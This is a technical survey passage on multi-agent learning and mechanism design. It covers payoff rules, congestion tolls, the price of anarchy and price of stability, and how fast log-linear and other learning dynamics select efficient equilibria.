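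Any positive reward for sharing a site can make even the best equilibrium inefficient. Suppose j agents can watch a common site worth 1, and all but one of them also have a private site worth slightly less than f(j). Every agent prefers the common site even when all the others are there, so they all choose it, and welfare at the only equilibrium is 1. The optimum is close to 1 + (j − 1)f(j). The price of stability can therefore be 1 only if f(j) is zero for every j above 1, which is the marginal contribution rule. But that rule gives agent 2 nothing for joining agent 1 at X, so its price of anarchy is one half.

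The table gives the best price of stability a designer can achieve for a required price of anarchy, if any number of agents may share a site.

| Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Highest possible guarantee for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 63% | 68% |
| 63.2% | 63.2% |

The last row is 1 − 1/e, the highest price of anarchy that any such rule can achieve. In 2009, Martin Gairing found a rule that achieves it. The rule gives about 0.42 to each of two agents at a site worth 1, 0.25 to each of three and 0.18 to each of four. These payoffs lie between marginal contributions, which are zero, and equal shares. Unless P = NP, no fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e when all agents have the same options.

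Gairing's rule can reduce welfare when learning would otherwise find the optimum. If at most ten agents can share a site, the version with the best worst-case guarantee gives each agent 0.065 when ten share a site worth 1. Suppose nine of the ten also have private sites worth 0.06 each. All ten agents choose the common site, so welfare is 1 instead of 1.54. This is the only equilibrium, so log-linear learning can't improve on it. Equal shares are an even worse general design, because they can lose almost half the optimal welfare even at the best equilibrium.

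### Removing the conflict with more information

These limits apply to local rules, under which an agent's payoff depends only on the value of the chosen site and the number of agents there. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that with one more piece of information, a designer can achieve both a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy of 1 − 1/e.

The information concerns chains of replacements. If agent 2 took over agent 1's site, agent 1 could move to a new site, or replace a third agent, who could then cover a new one. Each agent needs to know the value of the best uncovered site that such a chain could reach, including sites the agent can reach directly. The agent compares this value with that of the best site in their own choice set that no other agent is watching, which may be their current site.

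An agent receives its marginal contribution if its best option without sharing is at least as good as what it could free another agent to cover by taking that agent's place. Otherwise, it receives a payoff under Gairing's rule. In the X, Y, Z example, agent 2's best option without sharing is Z, which is worth nothing, but agent 2 could replace agent 1 at X and free agent 1 to cover Y. Agent 2 therefore receives a payoff under Gairing's rule for joining agent 1 at X. Agent 1 can cover Y itself, so it receives its marginal contribution. Once agent 2 is at X, that contribution is 0 at X and 1 at Y, so agent 1 moves to Y.

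The switch is off at the optimum because no chain there can cover a site worth more than the agent's own best option. Carrying out such a chain would raise welfare, which is already at its maximum. All agents therefore receive their marginal contributions, and none gains by leaving the optimum.

Under this rule, log-linear learning lacks the guarantee it has under marginal contributions. When agent 2 moves from Z to X, its payoff rises but welfare stays at 1, so welfare is no longer an exact potential. The new price of stability means that the optimum is an equilibrium, but noisy learning may not select it.

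### Tolls face the same trade-off

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, found a similar conflict when a planner sets tolls. They also consider local rules, which set each road's toll using only that road's travel-time function. The table gives worst-case ratios of total travel time to its minimum, so lower is better.

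| Toll | Affine costs, worst equilibrium | Affine costs, best equilibrium | Quadratic costs, worst equilibrium | Quadratic costs, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.577 | 9.583 | 2.361 |
| Marginal-cost toll | 3 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Local toll with the best worst case | 2.012 | 2.012 | 5.101 | 5.101 |

The marginal-cost toll from the previous section charges drivers for the delay they cause others. Up to rescaling, it is the only local toll with a price of stability of 1. Suppose a planner charges more than this on a busy road, and one more driver can choose between that road and an empty one. We can then set the empty road's travel time so that the driver avoids the busy road even though taking it would lower total travel time. If the planner charges too little, we can set the empty road's travel time so that the driver takes the busy road even though the empty one would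 give a lower total.

Paccagnan and colleagues computed that, under this toll, total travel time in the worst equilibrium is 3 times the optimum when each road's travel time is affine in the number of drivers, and 13 times when it is quadratic. An example with three drivers reaches the affine ratio of 3. Each driver has a wide road, which takes 1 minute per driver on it, and a narrow road, which takes 2 minutes per driver. Each driver can take a direct route, which uses their own two roads, or a detour, which uses the other two drivers' narrow roads and the next driver's wide road, with the drivers ordered in a circle.

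If all drivers take their direct routes, each needs 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all take their detours, every narrow road carries two drivers, so each driver needs 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27. Without tolls, a driver who then switched to the direct route would need 2 + 6 = 8 minutes instead of 9. The direct route is better whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is optimal.

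The marginal-cost toll adds the equivalent of 4 minutes to the detour and 5 minutes to the direct route. Both now come to 13 minutes, so no driver gains by switching alone and the detours become a second equilibrium. The toll correctly reflects that one driver switching would leave total travel time at 27 minutes, but the total falls only if more than one driver switches. Log-linear learning still selects the direct routes.

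A driver who cares only about everyone's total travel time has the same incentives as one who pays the marginal-cost toll, so research on altruism finds the same price of anarchy. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues report that if drivers put weight α on the total and 1 − α on their own time, the price of anarchy for affine costs is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). It rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

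When users share the cost of network links, the loss at equilibrium can become unbounded if they are fully altruistic. Suppose two users share a link that costs 1,000, although a link that costs 1 is available. A selfish user would switch to pay 1 instead of 500. But a user who cares only about the total cost would stay, because moving alone would raise it to 1,001.

Aligning incentives with the total does not always create this problem. If all drivers choose one road from the same list and travel times are linear, full altruism lowers the price of anarchy from 4/3 to 1. The marginal-cost toll also becomes optimal as traffic grows on a fixed network. The ratios of 3 and 13 are worst cases over all networks.

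The toll that minimises the price of anarchy has the opposite weakness. Chandan and colleagues prove that its price of stability equals its price of anarchy whenever a resource's cost is convex and never falls as use rises. The worst game resembles the one with a common site and private sites. Its only equilibrium has all drivers on one road, although some would take separate roads in the optimum.

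The bounds also cover potential minimisers. The worst game under this toll has only one equilibrium, so log-linear learning can end at 2.012 times the optimal cost. Under the marginal-cost toll, it ends at the optimum. If a planner expects drivers to reach the potential minimiser, even charging no toll is better than this toll, because the cost is then at most about 1.577 times the optimal cost.

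For affine costs, local tolls can improve either the price of anarchy or the price of stability over untolled roads without worsening the other. One toll lowers the price of stability from 1.577 to at most 1.418 while keeping the price of anarchy at 2.5. Another lowers the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.381 while keeping the price of stability at 1.577.

A game with a high price of anarchy need not have a high price of stability. Chandan and colleagues prove that any affine game without tolls that has a price of anarchy of 2.5 has a price of stability of 1. In the 100,000 random four-driver games they generated, those with a very bad worst equilibrium also tended to have a good best one. Equilibrium selection can therefore matter most in the games where the worst equilibrium is most inefficient. By contrast, under the toll that minimises the worst-case price of anarchy, one game has a price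 of anarchy and a price of stability of 2.012.

### How to compute the best rule

The first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) reduces comparing every possible payoff rule on every possible game to a linear program. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve large ones quickly.

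To find the worst case, we can give each agent only two options, their choice in the equilibrium s and their choice in the optimum o. Removing other options cannot make s stop being an equilibrium. For each site, let a be the number of agents who use it only in s, b the number who use it only in o, and x the number who use it in both. Let w(j) be the welfare that j agents produce at a site worth 1. The designer looks for payoffs f and the smallest number μ that satisfy

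$$w(b+x) + a\,f(a+x) - b\,f(a+x+1) \le \mu\, w(a+x)$$

for every possible combination of a, b and x.

If we multiply each site's constraint by the site's value and add up the results, the welfare terms become W(o) and μW(s). The payoff terms become the total of what each agent would lose by switching alone from its choice in s to its choice in o. That total can't be negative when s is an equilibrium, so W(o) ≤ μW(s), and every equilibrium achieves at least 1/μ of the optimum. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden prove that the smallest μ gives the exact price of anarchy of the best rule. With at most n agents, the program has only n + 1 unknowns, and the number of constraints grows as n².

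Coverage shows what the program does. If j agents use a site in equilibrium and a different one uses it in the optimum, the constraint is

$$1 + j\,f(j) - f(j+1) \le \mu.$$

For marginal contributions, the left side is 2 when j is 1, so the guarantee is one half. Gairing's rule keeps the left side at about 1.58 for every group size j, so the guarantee is 63 per cent.

Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument, the standard method for bounding the price of anarchy, would not show this improvement. For welfare games, it requires payoffs to add up to no more than welfare, and equal shares then appear to be the best rule, with a guarantee of one half. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) extends the argument to include the difference between total payoffs and welfare. The extended version gives exact results for designed payoffs and tolls.

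To set tolls, the planner solves one program for each basic cost function, such as a constant, x or x², and combines the results. If a road takes 3 + 2x minutes with x drivers, its toll is three times the toll for a constant plus twice the toll for x. To limit the price of stability as well, Chandan and colleagues add constraints on the potential. With these constraints the problem is no longer fully linear, but a planner can solve it as a series of linear programs.

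In the schemes that Paccagnan and colleagues compare, tolls that use information about the whole network improve the worst case only slightly, from 2.012 to 2 for affine costs and from 5.101 to 5 for quadratic costs. Tolls that do not change with traffic can achieve 2.15 and 5.33, so a planner who cannot adjust tolls loses little for these low-degree costs.

### Matching payoffs to the learning rule

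The best choice of payoffs depends on where learning stops. Marginal-contribution payoffs make the potential equal to welfare, so they suit agents who reach the potential maximiser. If agents may stop at any equilibrium, as many simpler learners do, Gairing's rule gives a better welfare guarantee in coverage games.

A designer may not be sure which case applies. Suppose learning reaches the potential maximiser with probability q and otherwise stops at the worst equilibrium. In coverage games, marginal contributions then guarantee average welfare of (1 + q)/2 times the optimum. This exceeds the 63 per cent guaranteed by Gairing's rule if q is above about 0.26, so marginal contributions are the better choice even when selection is fairly unreliable.

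Tolls require more confidence in the learning rule because the worst equilibria under marginal-cost tolls are so inefficient. By the same calculation, the marginal-cost toll has the better guarantee if q is above about 0.49 for affine costs, or about 0.66 for quadratic costs. Here q should be the probability of reaching the potential minimiser in the time available, so a planner who can't wait for the long run may prefer the toll with the best worst case.

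## How long does log-linear learning take to reach the potential maximiser?

Log-linear learning stays near the potential maximiser only if noise is low. But players leave a worse equilibrium only by making mistakes, and low noise makes mistakes rare. In some games, leaving it would take so long that the long-run prediction is of no practical use.

### Low noise makes escape slow

If a hare in the earlier stag hunt is worth 1 instead of 3, two stag hunters still get 4 each and a lone stag hunter still gets nothing. A hunter now loses 3 by leaving stag-stag and 1 by leaving hare-hare, so the potentials of the two equilibria swap. Log-linear learning then selects stag-stag, which is also better for both hunters.

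Suppose both hunters start with hare. In each round, the hunter whose turn it is switches to stag with probability 1/(1 + e^β), so the first switch takes 1 + e^β rounds on average. When noise is low, the partner is then about as likely to follow as the first hunter is to switch back, and the hunters need about 2e^β + 3 rounds to reach stag-stag.

| β | Long-run share of time at stag-stag | Average rounds from hare-hare to stag-stag |
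|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8 |
| 1 | 81% | 9 |
| 2 | 98% | 18 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 43 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 300 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 44,000 |

A β of 2 or 3 is a good compromise here. Raising it further gains almost nothing and costs a lot of time.

The usual measure of speed is the mixing time, the number of rounds it takes, from any starting profile, for the probability of every event to come within some margin (often one quarter) of its long-run value. Auletta and colleagues prove that in two-player coordination games like this one, the mixing time grows in proportion to e^(δβ), where δ is the smaller of the two losses from leaving an equilibrium (1 in the example).

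A similar rule holds for potential games in general. To get from one profile to another with at least as high a potential, players may have to pass through profiles where the potential is lower. For each such pair, take the path on which the potential falls least below its starting value, and let ζ be the largest of these falls over all pairs. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, show that if ζ is positive, the mixing time grows roughly like e^(βζ) at low noise. They also show that if every player has an action that is best whatever the others do, the mixing time stays below a limit that does not depend on β.

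When mixing is slow, the stationary distribution can be a poor forecast. At β = 10, the hunters would most likely hunt only hare for the first thousand rounds. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a distribution metastable if play stays close to it for a long time before moving on, and they study such distributions on rings and fully connected networks.

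### A bound for all potential games

Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound for general potential games on the time log-linear learning needs to bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum. They assume n players with m actions each, where m is at least 4, and payoffs and a potential between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and the second-highest value of the potential, and K the number of profiles within ε/2 of the highest. The theorem requires

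$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{\max\{\varepsilon/2,\ \Delta\}}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{m^n-K}{K}\Bigl(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}-1\Bigr)\right),$$

and the guarantee then holds after

$$t \ge \frac{25\,n^2 m^5}{16\pi^2}\;e^{4\beta}\left(\ln\ln m^n+\ln\beta+2\ln\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds.

A large gap Δ permits more noise because players can more easily tell the best profile from the rest. If the gap is tiny, ε/2 replaces Δ in the formula, since it hardly matters whether players end up at the best profile or one almost as good.

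The proof splits the allowed error ε into two halves. The first covers the distance between the stationary distribution and the optimum, and β must be large enough that the inferior profiles, of which there are up to m^n, have little total probability. The second covers the distance between play after t rounds and the stationary distribution. To bound it, Maddux and colleagues use relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and show that it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every round, though that percentage may be very small. Their estimate of the percentage contains a factor e^(−β) for the rarest profile in the long run and three more such factors for the least likely choice a player can make. Together, these four factors produce the e^(4β).

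Substituting the required β gives a time bound that grows roughly like (m^n/ε)^(4/max{ε/2, Δ}). Maddux and colleagues' short summary of the theorem omits the 4. For a fixed gap Δ, the bound is polynomial in 1/ε, though the degree can be very high. Earlier bounds for special classes of games were exponential in 1/ε.

### What the bound means for 64 profiles

Suppose three players have four actions each, giving 64 profiles. Let ε be 0.1 and Δ be 0.2, and let only one profile be within ε/2 of the best. The required β is then 5 ln(63 × 39), or about 39, and the theorem guarantees success after about 10⁷² rounds. Halving ε would multiply the number of rounds by about 1.5 million. If the payoffs were known, a computer could find the best profile by comparing all 64.

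The theorem does not imply that learning takes anywhere near that long. Here are two identical-interest games with these values of n, m, ε, Δ and K.

In one game, each player's payoff is 1, minus 0.2 for every player who does not choose action 1. Action 1 is always best, so players adopt it almost as soon as they get a turn. At β = 39, the expected potential is within 0.1 of the maximum after five rounds, whatever the starting profile.

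In the other, everyone gets 1 if all choose action 1, 0.8 if all choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. If the players start with action 2, they take about 12 trillion rounds on average to make the first mistake. But they don't need such low noise. At β = 7, the long-run average potential is already 0.92, and the first mistake comes after about 90 rounds.

Much of the 10⁷² figure comes from the proof technique. An older bound, from the 2012 paper by Auletta and colleagues, contains e^β where the newer one has e^(4β). Using the older bound for the second half of the error lowers the guarantee at the same β to about 10²⁰ rounds. Maddux and colleagues leave lower bounds, which would show how much further the guarantee could be reduced, to future work.

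### Why no rule can be fast in every game

In some games, even the best possible bound must grow exponentially with the number of players. One is the OR game described earlier, where each of n players loses 1 unless all of them choose 0. As long as at least two players choose 1, nobody can change anyone's payoff by switching alone, so players choose between 0 and 1 at random. Auletta and colleagues show that once noise is low enough for the players to spend half their time at the optimum, the mixing time is at least of order 2^n, which is about a million rounds for 20 players.

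Identical interests do not remove the difficulty, since every player in the OR game has the same payoff. Trying a bad profile gives no clue about which of the others is good, so if the good profile could be anywhere, a rule that learns about payoffs only by trying profiles must try about half of them on average.

Games whose payoffs do offer clues can also be hard. Suppose some pairs of people in a group are rivals, each person joins one of two teams, and everyone's payoff is the number of rival pairs that the teams separate. This payoff is the potential, and maximising it is an NP-hard problem known as maximum cut. Even getting within 5 per cent of the maximum is NP-hard. A computer can simulate a round of log-linear learning quickly, so if the rule reliably found the best teams within a polynomial number of rounds, the simulation would solve maximum cut efficiently. Most computer scientists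 believe this is impossible. Maddux and colleagues give essentially this reason for the exponential term in their bound.

Finding an equilibrium can be much easier than finding the potential maximiser. According to *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026), standard algorithms such as gradient descent can find approximate equilibria of potential games in reasonable time, unless the required precision is exponentially fine.

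### Interchangeable players

Learning can be much faster if only the number of players choosing each action matters, not who chooses it. A hundred players with four actions each have about 10⁶⁰ profiles but only 176,851 possible combinations of head counts.

Ordinary log-linear learning does not take full advantage of this because it weights individual profiles, so it spends a large share of the time at head counts that many profiles produce, even if their potential is low. Shah and Shin (2010), in *Dynamics in Congestion Games*, changed the revision rate so that each player revises at a rate inversely proportional to the number of players using the same action. The total revision rate is then the same for every action in use, and the long-run probability of a head count is proportional to e^(βΦ), however many profiles produce it.

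In the OR game with 20 players, there are 21 possible head counts. Under the modified rule, the players spend half their time at the optimum when β = 3, whereas the ordinary rule requires β = 13.9. The number of players choosing 1 drifts up and down at random, and even if it starts at 20, it reaches zero after about 760 revisions on average. However, players must know how many others share their action.

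Shah and Shin proved that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of players, n, if the potential changes only gradually with the share of players using each action. The time still grows exponentially with 1/ε and with the number of actions. Maddux and colleagues drop the assumption of gradual change and obtain a bound that is polynomial in n and 1/ε. However, for four actions and a gap of 0.2, their explicit formula grows like the 46th power of n.

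### Groups of interchangeable players

Real systems often contain several kinds of players. Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, group players who have the same available actions and let payoffs depend on how many players in each group choose each action.

They show that even two groups can make selection harder. Suppose n players choose among three resources. With k users, resource 1 produces 2k, resource 2 produces 3k up to a limit of 1.5n, and resource 3 produces k. Each player receives their marginal contribution. If everyone can use every resource, then in every equilibrium half the players use resource 1 and half use resource 2, and welfare is 2.5n. Now let half the players choose between resources 1 and 2 and the other half between 2 and 3. The optimum is still 2.5n, but the players can get stuck with the first half at resource 2 and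 the second half at resource 3, where welfare is 2n. A player from the second half would add nothing by moving to resource 2, which is already at its limit, and a player from the first half would produce less at resource 1.

Borowski and Marden adapt Shah and Shin's rule so that a player's revision rate depends on how many members of their own group use the same action. For a fixed number of groups and actions, the time then grows only like n log log n, again if the potential changes gradually. It stays roughly linear in n if players enter and leave slowly enough.

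This result describes how the learning time grows with n, but its constants are enormous. With two groups, three resources and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires β to be at least 398, so the e^(3β) in the bound exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰.

Their computed examples are far more encouraging. In one, two groups of seven players choose among resources, while a third group has only one action and contributes nothing. The table shows the expected number of updates before welfare gets close to 98 per cent of the maximum, with the noise set separately for each rule.

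| Size of the idle group | Ordinary log-linear learning | Shah and Shin's rule | Borowski and Marden's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,430 | 1,325 | 743 |
| 50 | 40,250 | 3,342 | 743 |
| 500 | 323,277 | 15,550 | 743 |

Idle players get most of the turns under the ordinary rule, whereas under Borowski and Marden's rule the idle group's share of turns stays the same however large the group is. Borowski and Marden admit that the example may look contrived but expect similar results whenever a large group contributes little.

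They also simulated sensors that choose among four regions, each with a target worth between 1 and 4. One strong sensor detects a target in its region with probability 0.9, five moderate ones with probability 0.5, and a varying number of weak ones with probability 0.05. Each sensor's payoff is its marginal contribution to welfare, and the sensors start at a bad equilibrium where the weak ones watch the most valuable targets. The ordinary rule reached 98 per cent of the best welfare sooner when there were few weak sensors, and the modified rule did when there were many. At intermediate numbers, the modified rule was faster by about 1,000 rounds. The strong sensor's choice matters a lot, and under the ordinary rule it rarely gets a turn to revise that choice when there are many other sensors. Both rules took far less time than their worst cases.

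### Local interaction

Players can also coordinate quickly if each interacts with only a few others. In the network game described earlier, each of two linked players gets 1 + α if both use convention x, 1 if both use y, and 0 if they use different conventions. Suppose α is one half and 100 players all start with y.

On a ring, the first agent to switch to x loses 2. Each neighbour then gains 0.5 by following, and x spreads around the ring without further mistakes. The potential has to fall by only 2, however long the ring is. If every agent is linked to every other, 40 agents must switch at a loss before the next one gains, and the potential falls by 2,010. Part of the difference arises because agents with more links have larger total payoffs, but averaging payoffs over each agent's links still leaves a fall of about 20, compared with 1 on the ring. In the fully linked network, this fall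 grows with the number of agents, so at a fixed noise level the waiting time grows exponentially.

Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi studied this effect in 2010 for innovations that spread through social networks. According to Borowski and Marden's summary of the result, log-linear learning converges quickly if the network and all its parts have sufficiently few links. In the worst case, the convergence time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

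Auletta and colleagues give a related bound on the mixing time, based on the network's cutwidth. The cutwidth is the largest number of links crossing any gap when the agents are arranged in a line that makes this number as small as possible. It is 2 for a ring and 2,500 for 100 agents who are all linked to each other. The bound is exponential in β times the cutwidth, but otherwise only polynomial in the number of agents.

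### Less information and noisier payoffs

For binary log-linear learning, in which a player compares the current action with one random alternative, Maddux and colleagues prove a bound 8 times the one for the ordinary rule. Since the binary version uses two payoffs per round instead of one for each of the m actions, its guarantee per observed payoff is better when there are more than 16 actions. They note that this may mean two payoffs are enough, or just that their bound for the ordinary rule is loose.

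They also allow errors of up to ξ in the payoffs that players observe. Such errors change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most e^(2βξ), so they matter little in any one choice if ξ is far below 1/β, but their effects can accumulate over many rounds. The theorem accounts for this with an extra loss proportional to ξ. The multiplier is so large that in the game with 64 profiles, the guarantee is useful only if errors are smaller than 10⁻²⁰. Some of this strictness is justified, since Brown and colleagues' examples in an earlier section show that tiny errors can ruin the outcome in large games. A similar theorem covers players who occasionally choose an action at random.

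Errors in communication can do much less harm. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents who want to match their neighbours but learn their neighbours' actions over unreliable links. If each message is wrong with probability p, and agents average over many messages before they revise, the long-run distribution is exactly that of log-linear learning with β(1 − 2p) in place of β. If one message in ten is wrong, β effectively falls by a fifth, which agents can offset by raising β by a quarter. If agents rely on a single message from each neighbour, the equivalence holds only approximately, and only when β is small. Repeating each message brings them closer to the exact result but requires more communication per revision.

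## Do other learning rules find the best equilibrium when all players want the same thing?

In an identical-interest game, log-linear learning eventually finds the best equilibrium because the players' mistakes let them leave worse equilibria. Many simpler rules allow no mistakes and usually settle much sooner, but the equilibrium they reach depends on where the players start. It may be a bad one even though potential and welfare are perfectly aligned. Such a rule can still do well on average if most starting points lead to the best equilibrium.

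### Four rules without mistakes

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each player gets 1 if both choose A, w > 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. We can compare four well-known learning rules in this game.

- Under best response, one player at a time switches to the action that pays most against the other's current action.
- Under fictitious play, both players move every round, and each chooses the best reply to the frequencies with which the other has used each action so far.
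- Under replicator dynamics, players randomise. The probability p of an action changes at the rate p(u − ū), where u is the action's expected payoff against the other's current probabilities and ū is the player's current average payoff.
- Under gradient ascent, players also randomise, and each shifts probability in the direction that raises their own expected payoff fastest. With two actions, the probability of A changes at half the difference between the payoffs of A and B, until it reaches 0 or 1.

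Once both players choose A, none of these rules takes them to B, however large w is. If they start with different actions, the outcome depends on the rule. Under best response, the first to move copies the other, so the order of moves decides which action they settle on. Under fictitious play, each copies the other's first action, so their actions differ again. Each has then used both actions once, and B is the better reply to an even mix, so both choose B from then on.

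Under gradient ascent, let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose A. Then

$$\dot x = \frac{w+1}{2}\left(y - \frac{w}{w+1}\right), \qquad \dot y = \frac{w+1}{2}\left(x - \frac{w}{w+1}\right).$$

Adding the two equations shows that x + y always moves away from 2w/(w + 1). Both players end up at A if the sum starts above this value and at B if it starts below. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its region of attraction. For A-A, this region is a triangle in the corner of the unit square with area 2/(w + 1)², or about 22 per cent of all starting points when w is 2.

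Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated the regions for replicator dynamics in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. When w is 2, the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant during play. At the mixed equilibrium, where both players choose A with probability two-thirds, this ratio is 1, so it must also be 1 at every start that leads there. These starts form a curve that separates the two regions. B-B attracts 73.6 per cent of the square and A-A the other 26.4 per cent.

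These figures come from a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 4. Subtracting 4 from a player's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag changes only the nonstrategic part of the payoffs, and it turns the stag hunt into the game with w = 2, with hare in the role of B. The rules therefore behave identically in the two games, even though hare-hare is the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt and B-B is the better one in the game with w = 2.

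In the table, best response and fictitious play start from random actions, and replicator dynamics and gradient ascent start from random probabilities. Under best response, players also move in a random order. Welfare is shown as a share of the maximum.

| Rule | Ends at the potential maximiser | Average welfare, identical interests (w = 2) | Average welfare, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 50% | 75% | 70% |
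| Replicator dynamics | 74% | 87% | 56% |
| Fictitious play | 75% | 88% | 55% |
| Gradient ascent | 78% | 89% | 53% |
| Log-linear learning, vanishing noise | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Learning rules that end at the potential maximiser more often do better when players have identical interests but worse in the stag hunt.

### The average price of anarchy

Panageas and Piliouras proposed judging a learning rule by its average price of anarchy. This is the best possible welfare divided by the average welfare at the equilibria the rule reaches from uniformly random starting points. A value of 1 is optimal, and higher values are worse. The average price of anarchy lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy when those are also written as ratios of at least 1.

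In the game that pays 1 or w, the price of anarchy grows without limit as w grows. But Panageas and Piliouras proved that the average price of anarchy of replicator dynamics never exceeds about 1.21. This average is 1.15 when w is 2. As w grows, the worse equilibrium becomes worse relative to the better one, but fewer starting points lead to it. Under gradient ascent with w = 100, about one starting point in 5,000 leads to the worse equilibrium.

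They found a similar result for a central player who plays this game with its neighbours. The average price of anarchy is at most 1.42 for any w and any number of neighbours.

Replicator dynamics can also avoid bad mixed equilibria. Suppose N players each choose one of N machines, and a player's cost is the number of players on their machine. Every pure equilibrium has one player per machine, which is optimal. It is also an equilibrium for every player to choose a machine at random, but the expected number of players on the fullest machine then grows with N. From almost every starting point, replicator dynamics leads to one player per machine, so the average price of anarchy is 1.

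### Gradient ascent compared with replicator dynamics

Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, study a family of rules that includes both. If $x_a$ is the probability of a player's action a and $u_a$ its expected payoff, then

$$\dot x_a = x_a^q\left(u_a - \frac{\sum_b x_b^q\,u_b}{\sum_b x_b^q}\right).$$

Setting q = 1 gives replicator dynamics, and q = 0 gives gradient ascent (the paper uses the machine-learning term "gradient descent", although the players move up the gradient). With a higher q, players adjust the probabilities of rarely used actions more slowly in response to payoffs.

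They prove that in almost all finite potential games, every rule in this family converges to a Nash equilibrium from any start in which each action has positive probability. The potential rises until play comes to rest, and these games have only finitely many rest points, so play settles at one of them. A rest point can fail to be an equilibrium only if a player has stopped using an action that would give a higher payoff. Near such a point, the probability of that action grows, so play cannot converge there.

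To compare the equilibria that the rules reach, they focus on symmetric games with two players and two actions. Except for games in which one action is always better, they reduce these to a version of the game that pays each player 1 at A-A and w at B-B. In this version, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A gets c instead of 0, where c is less than 1. A player who switches alone from A-A loses 1 − c, and one who switches alone from B-B loses w. B-B is always payoff-dominant, but it is risk-dominant only if w is greater than 1 − c.

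Sakos and colleagues prove that gradient ascent gives higher average welfare than replicator dynamics exactly when the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. When a different equilibrium is risk-dominant, replicator dynamics gives higher average welfare. The table above has an example of each case.

In these games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the potential maximiser, so gradient ascent is the better rule when the potential maximiser is also the best equilibrium, as it always is when players have identical interests.

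The proof compares the boundaries between the regions of attraction. The boundary is a straight line under gradient ascent, but under replicator dynamics it curves so that the risk-dominant equilibrium attracts fewer starting points. For other values of q, the evidence comes from plots, in which the region of the risk-dominant equilibrium shrinks as q rises. The pattern is less clear in an asymmetric identical-interest game where the players get 1 or 2 for matching and −2 at one of the two mismatches, because the boundaries for different values of q cross.

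When the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, the average price of anarchy of gradient ascent is at most 2, however large w is, because the risk-dominant equilibrium attracts at least half of all starting points and average welfare is therefore at least half the maximum. No smaller bound holds. If c is just above 1 − w, a player who deviates alone loses almost the same amount at either equilibrium, and each equilibrium attracts about half of the starting points. For large w, average welfare is then only slightly more than half the maximum.

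Sakos and colleagues expect similar bounds for the other rules, based on their plots, and a short argument supports this. On the line x + y = 1, both players' probabilities respond equally fast to differences in payoff, so x + y falls there when B-B is risk-dominant. Players who start below the line therefore stay below it. B-B is the only equilibrium in that region, so it attracts at least half of all starts for every q.

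There is no such bound if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is not risk-dominant. For example, if w is 100 and a player who chooses B alone gets −899, gradient ascent leads to B-B from only 2 per cent of starting points, and the average price of anarchy is about 34.

Sakos and colleagues also simulated larger identical-interest games, with up to 20 actions per player. Both players get a positive payoff if they choose the same action and zero otherwise. They generated 100 random games of each size and ran both rules from 1,000 starting points in each game. For the sizes they report in detail, from 3 to 20 actions, the average price of anarchy was between 1.11 and 1.14 for gradient ascent and between 1.16 and 1.22 for replicator dynamics. The highest value in any of those games was 1.38.

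These games favour good outcomes because a player who deviates alone loses the most at the equilibrium with the highest payoff. All mismatches give the same payoff, so trying for the best equilibrium carries no special penalty.

### When one player cannot improve matters alone

A much older example of what such penalties can do is now known as the climbing game. Claus and Boutilier introduced it in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both get the payoff in the table.

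| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose any action, C has the highest expected payoff for both, so they start at C-C and each get 5. The row player then switches to B, which raises both payoffs to 6, and the column player follows, which raises them to 7. They stop there because a player who switches to A alone lowers the payoff to −30. The best outcome, 11 at A-A, is also an equilibrium, and log-linear learning would select it. But the common payoff has to fall to 0 or lower on the way from B-B to A-A.

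Claus and Boutilier studied players who use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to estimate the value of actions from the payoffs they receive. Some learners ignore the other player, while the rest track what the other player does and estimate the value of each pair of actions. Claus and Boutilier asked how the game's structure, the way players explore and what they can observe affect whether learning ends at an optimal or a suboptimal equilibrium. A learner who ignores the other player combines payoffs of 11 and −30 in its estimate for A, so A looks bad unless the other player already uses it often.

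Players can also get stuck when the potential has only one peak, if their actions are continuous and the payoffs have kinks. In an example by Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, two players choose numbers x and y between −100 and 100, and both get

$$5 - |x + y| - 0.1\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

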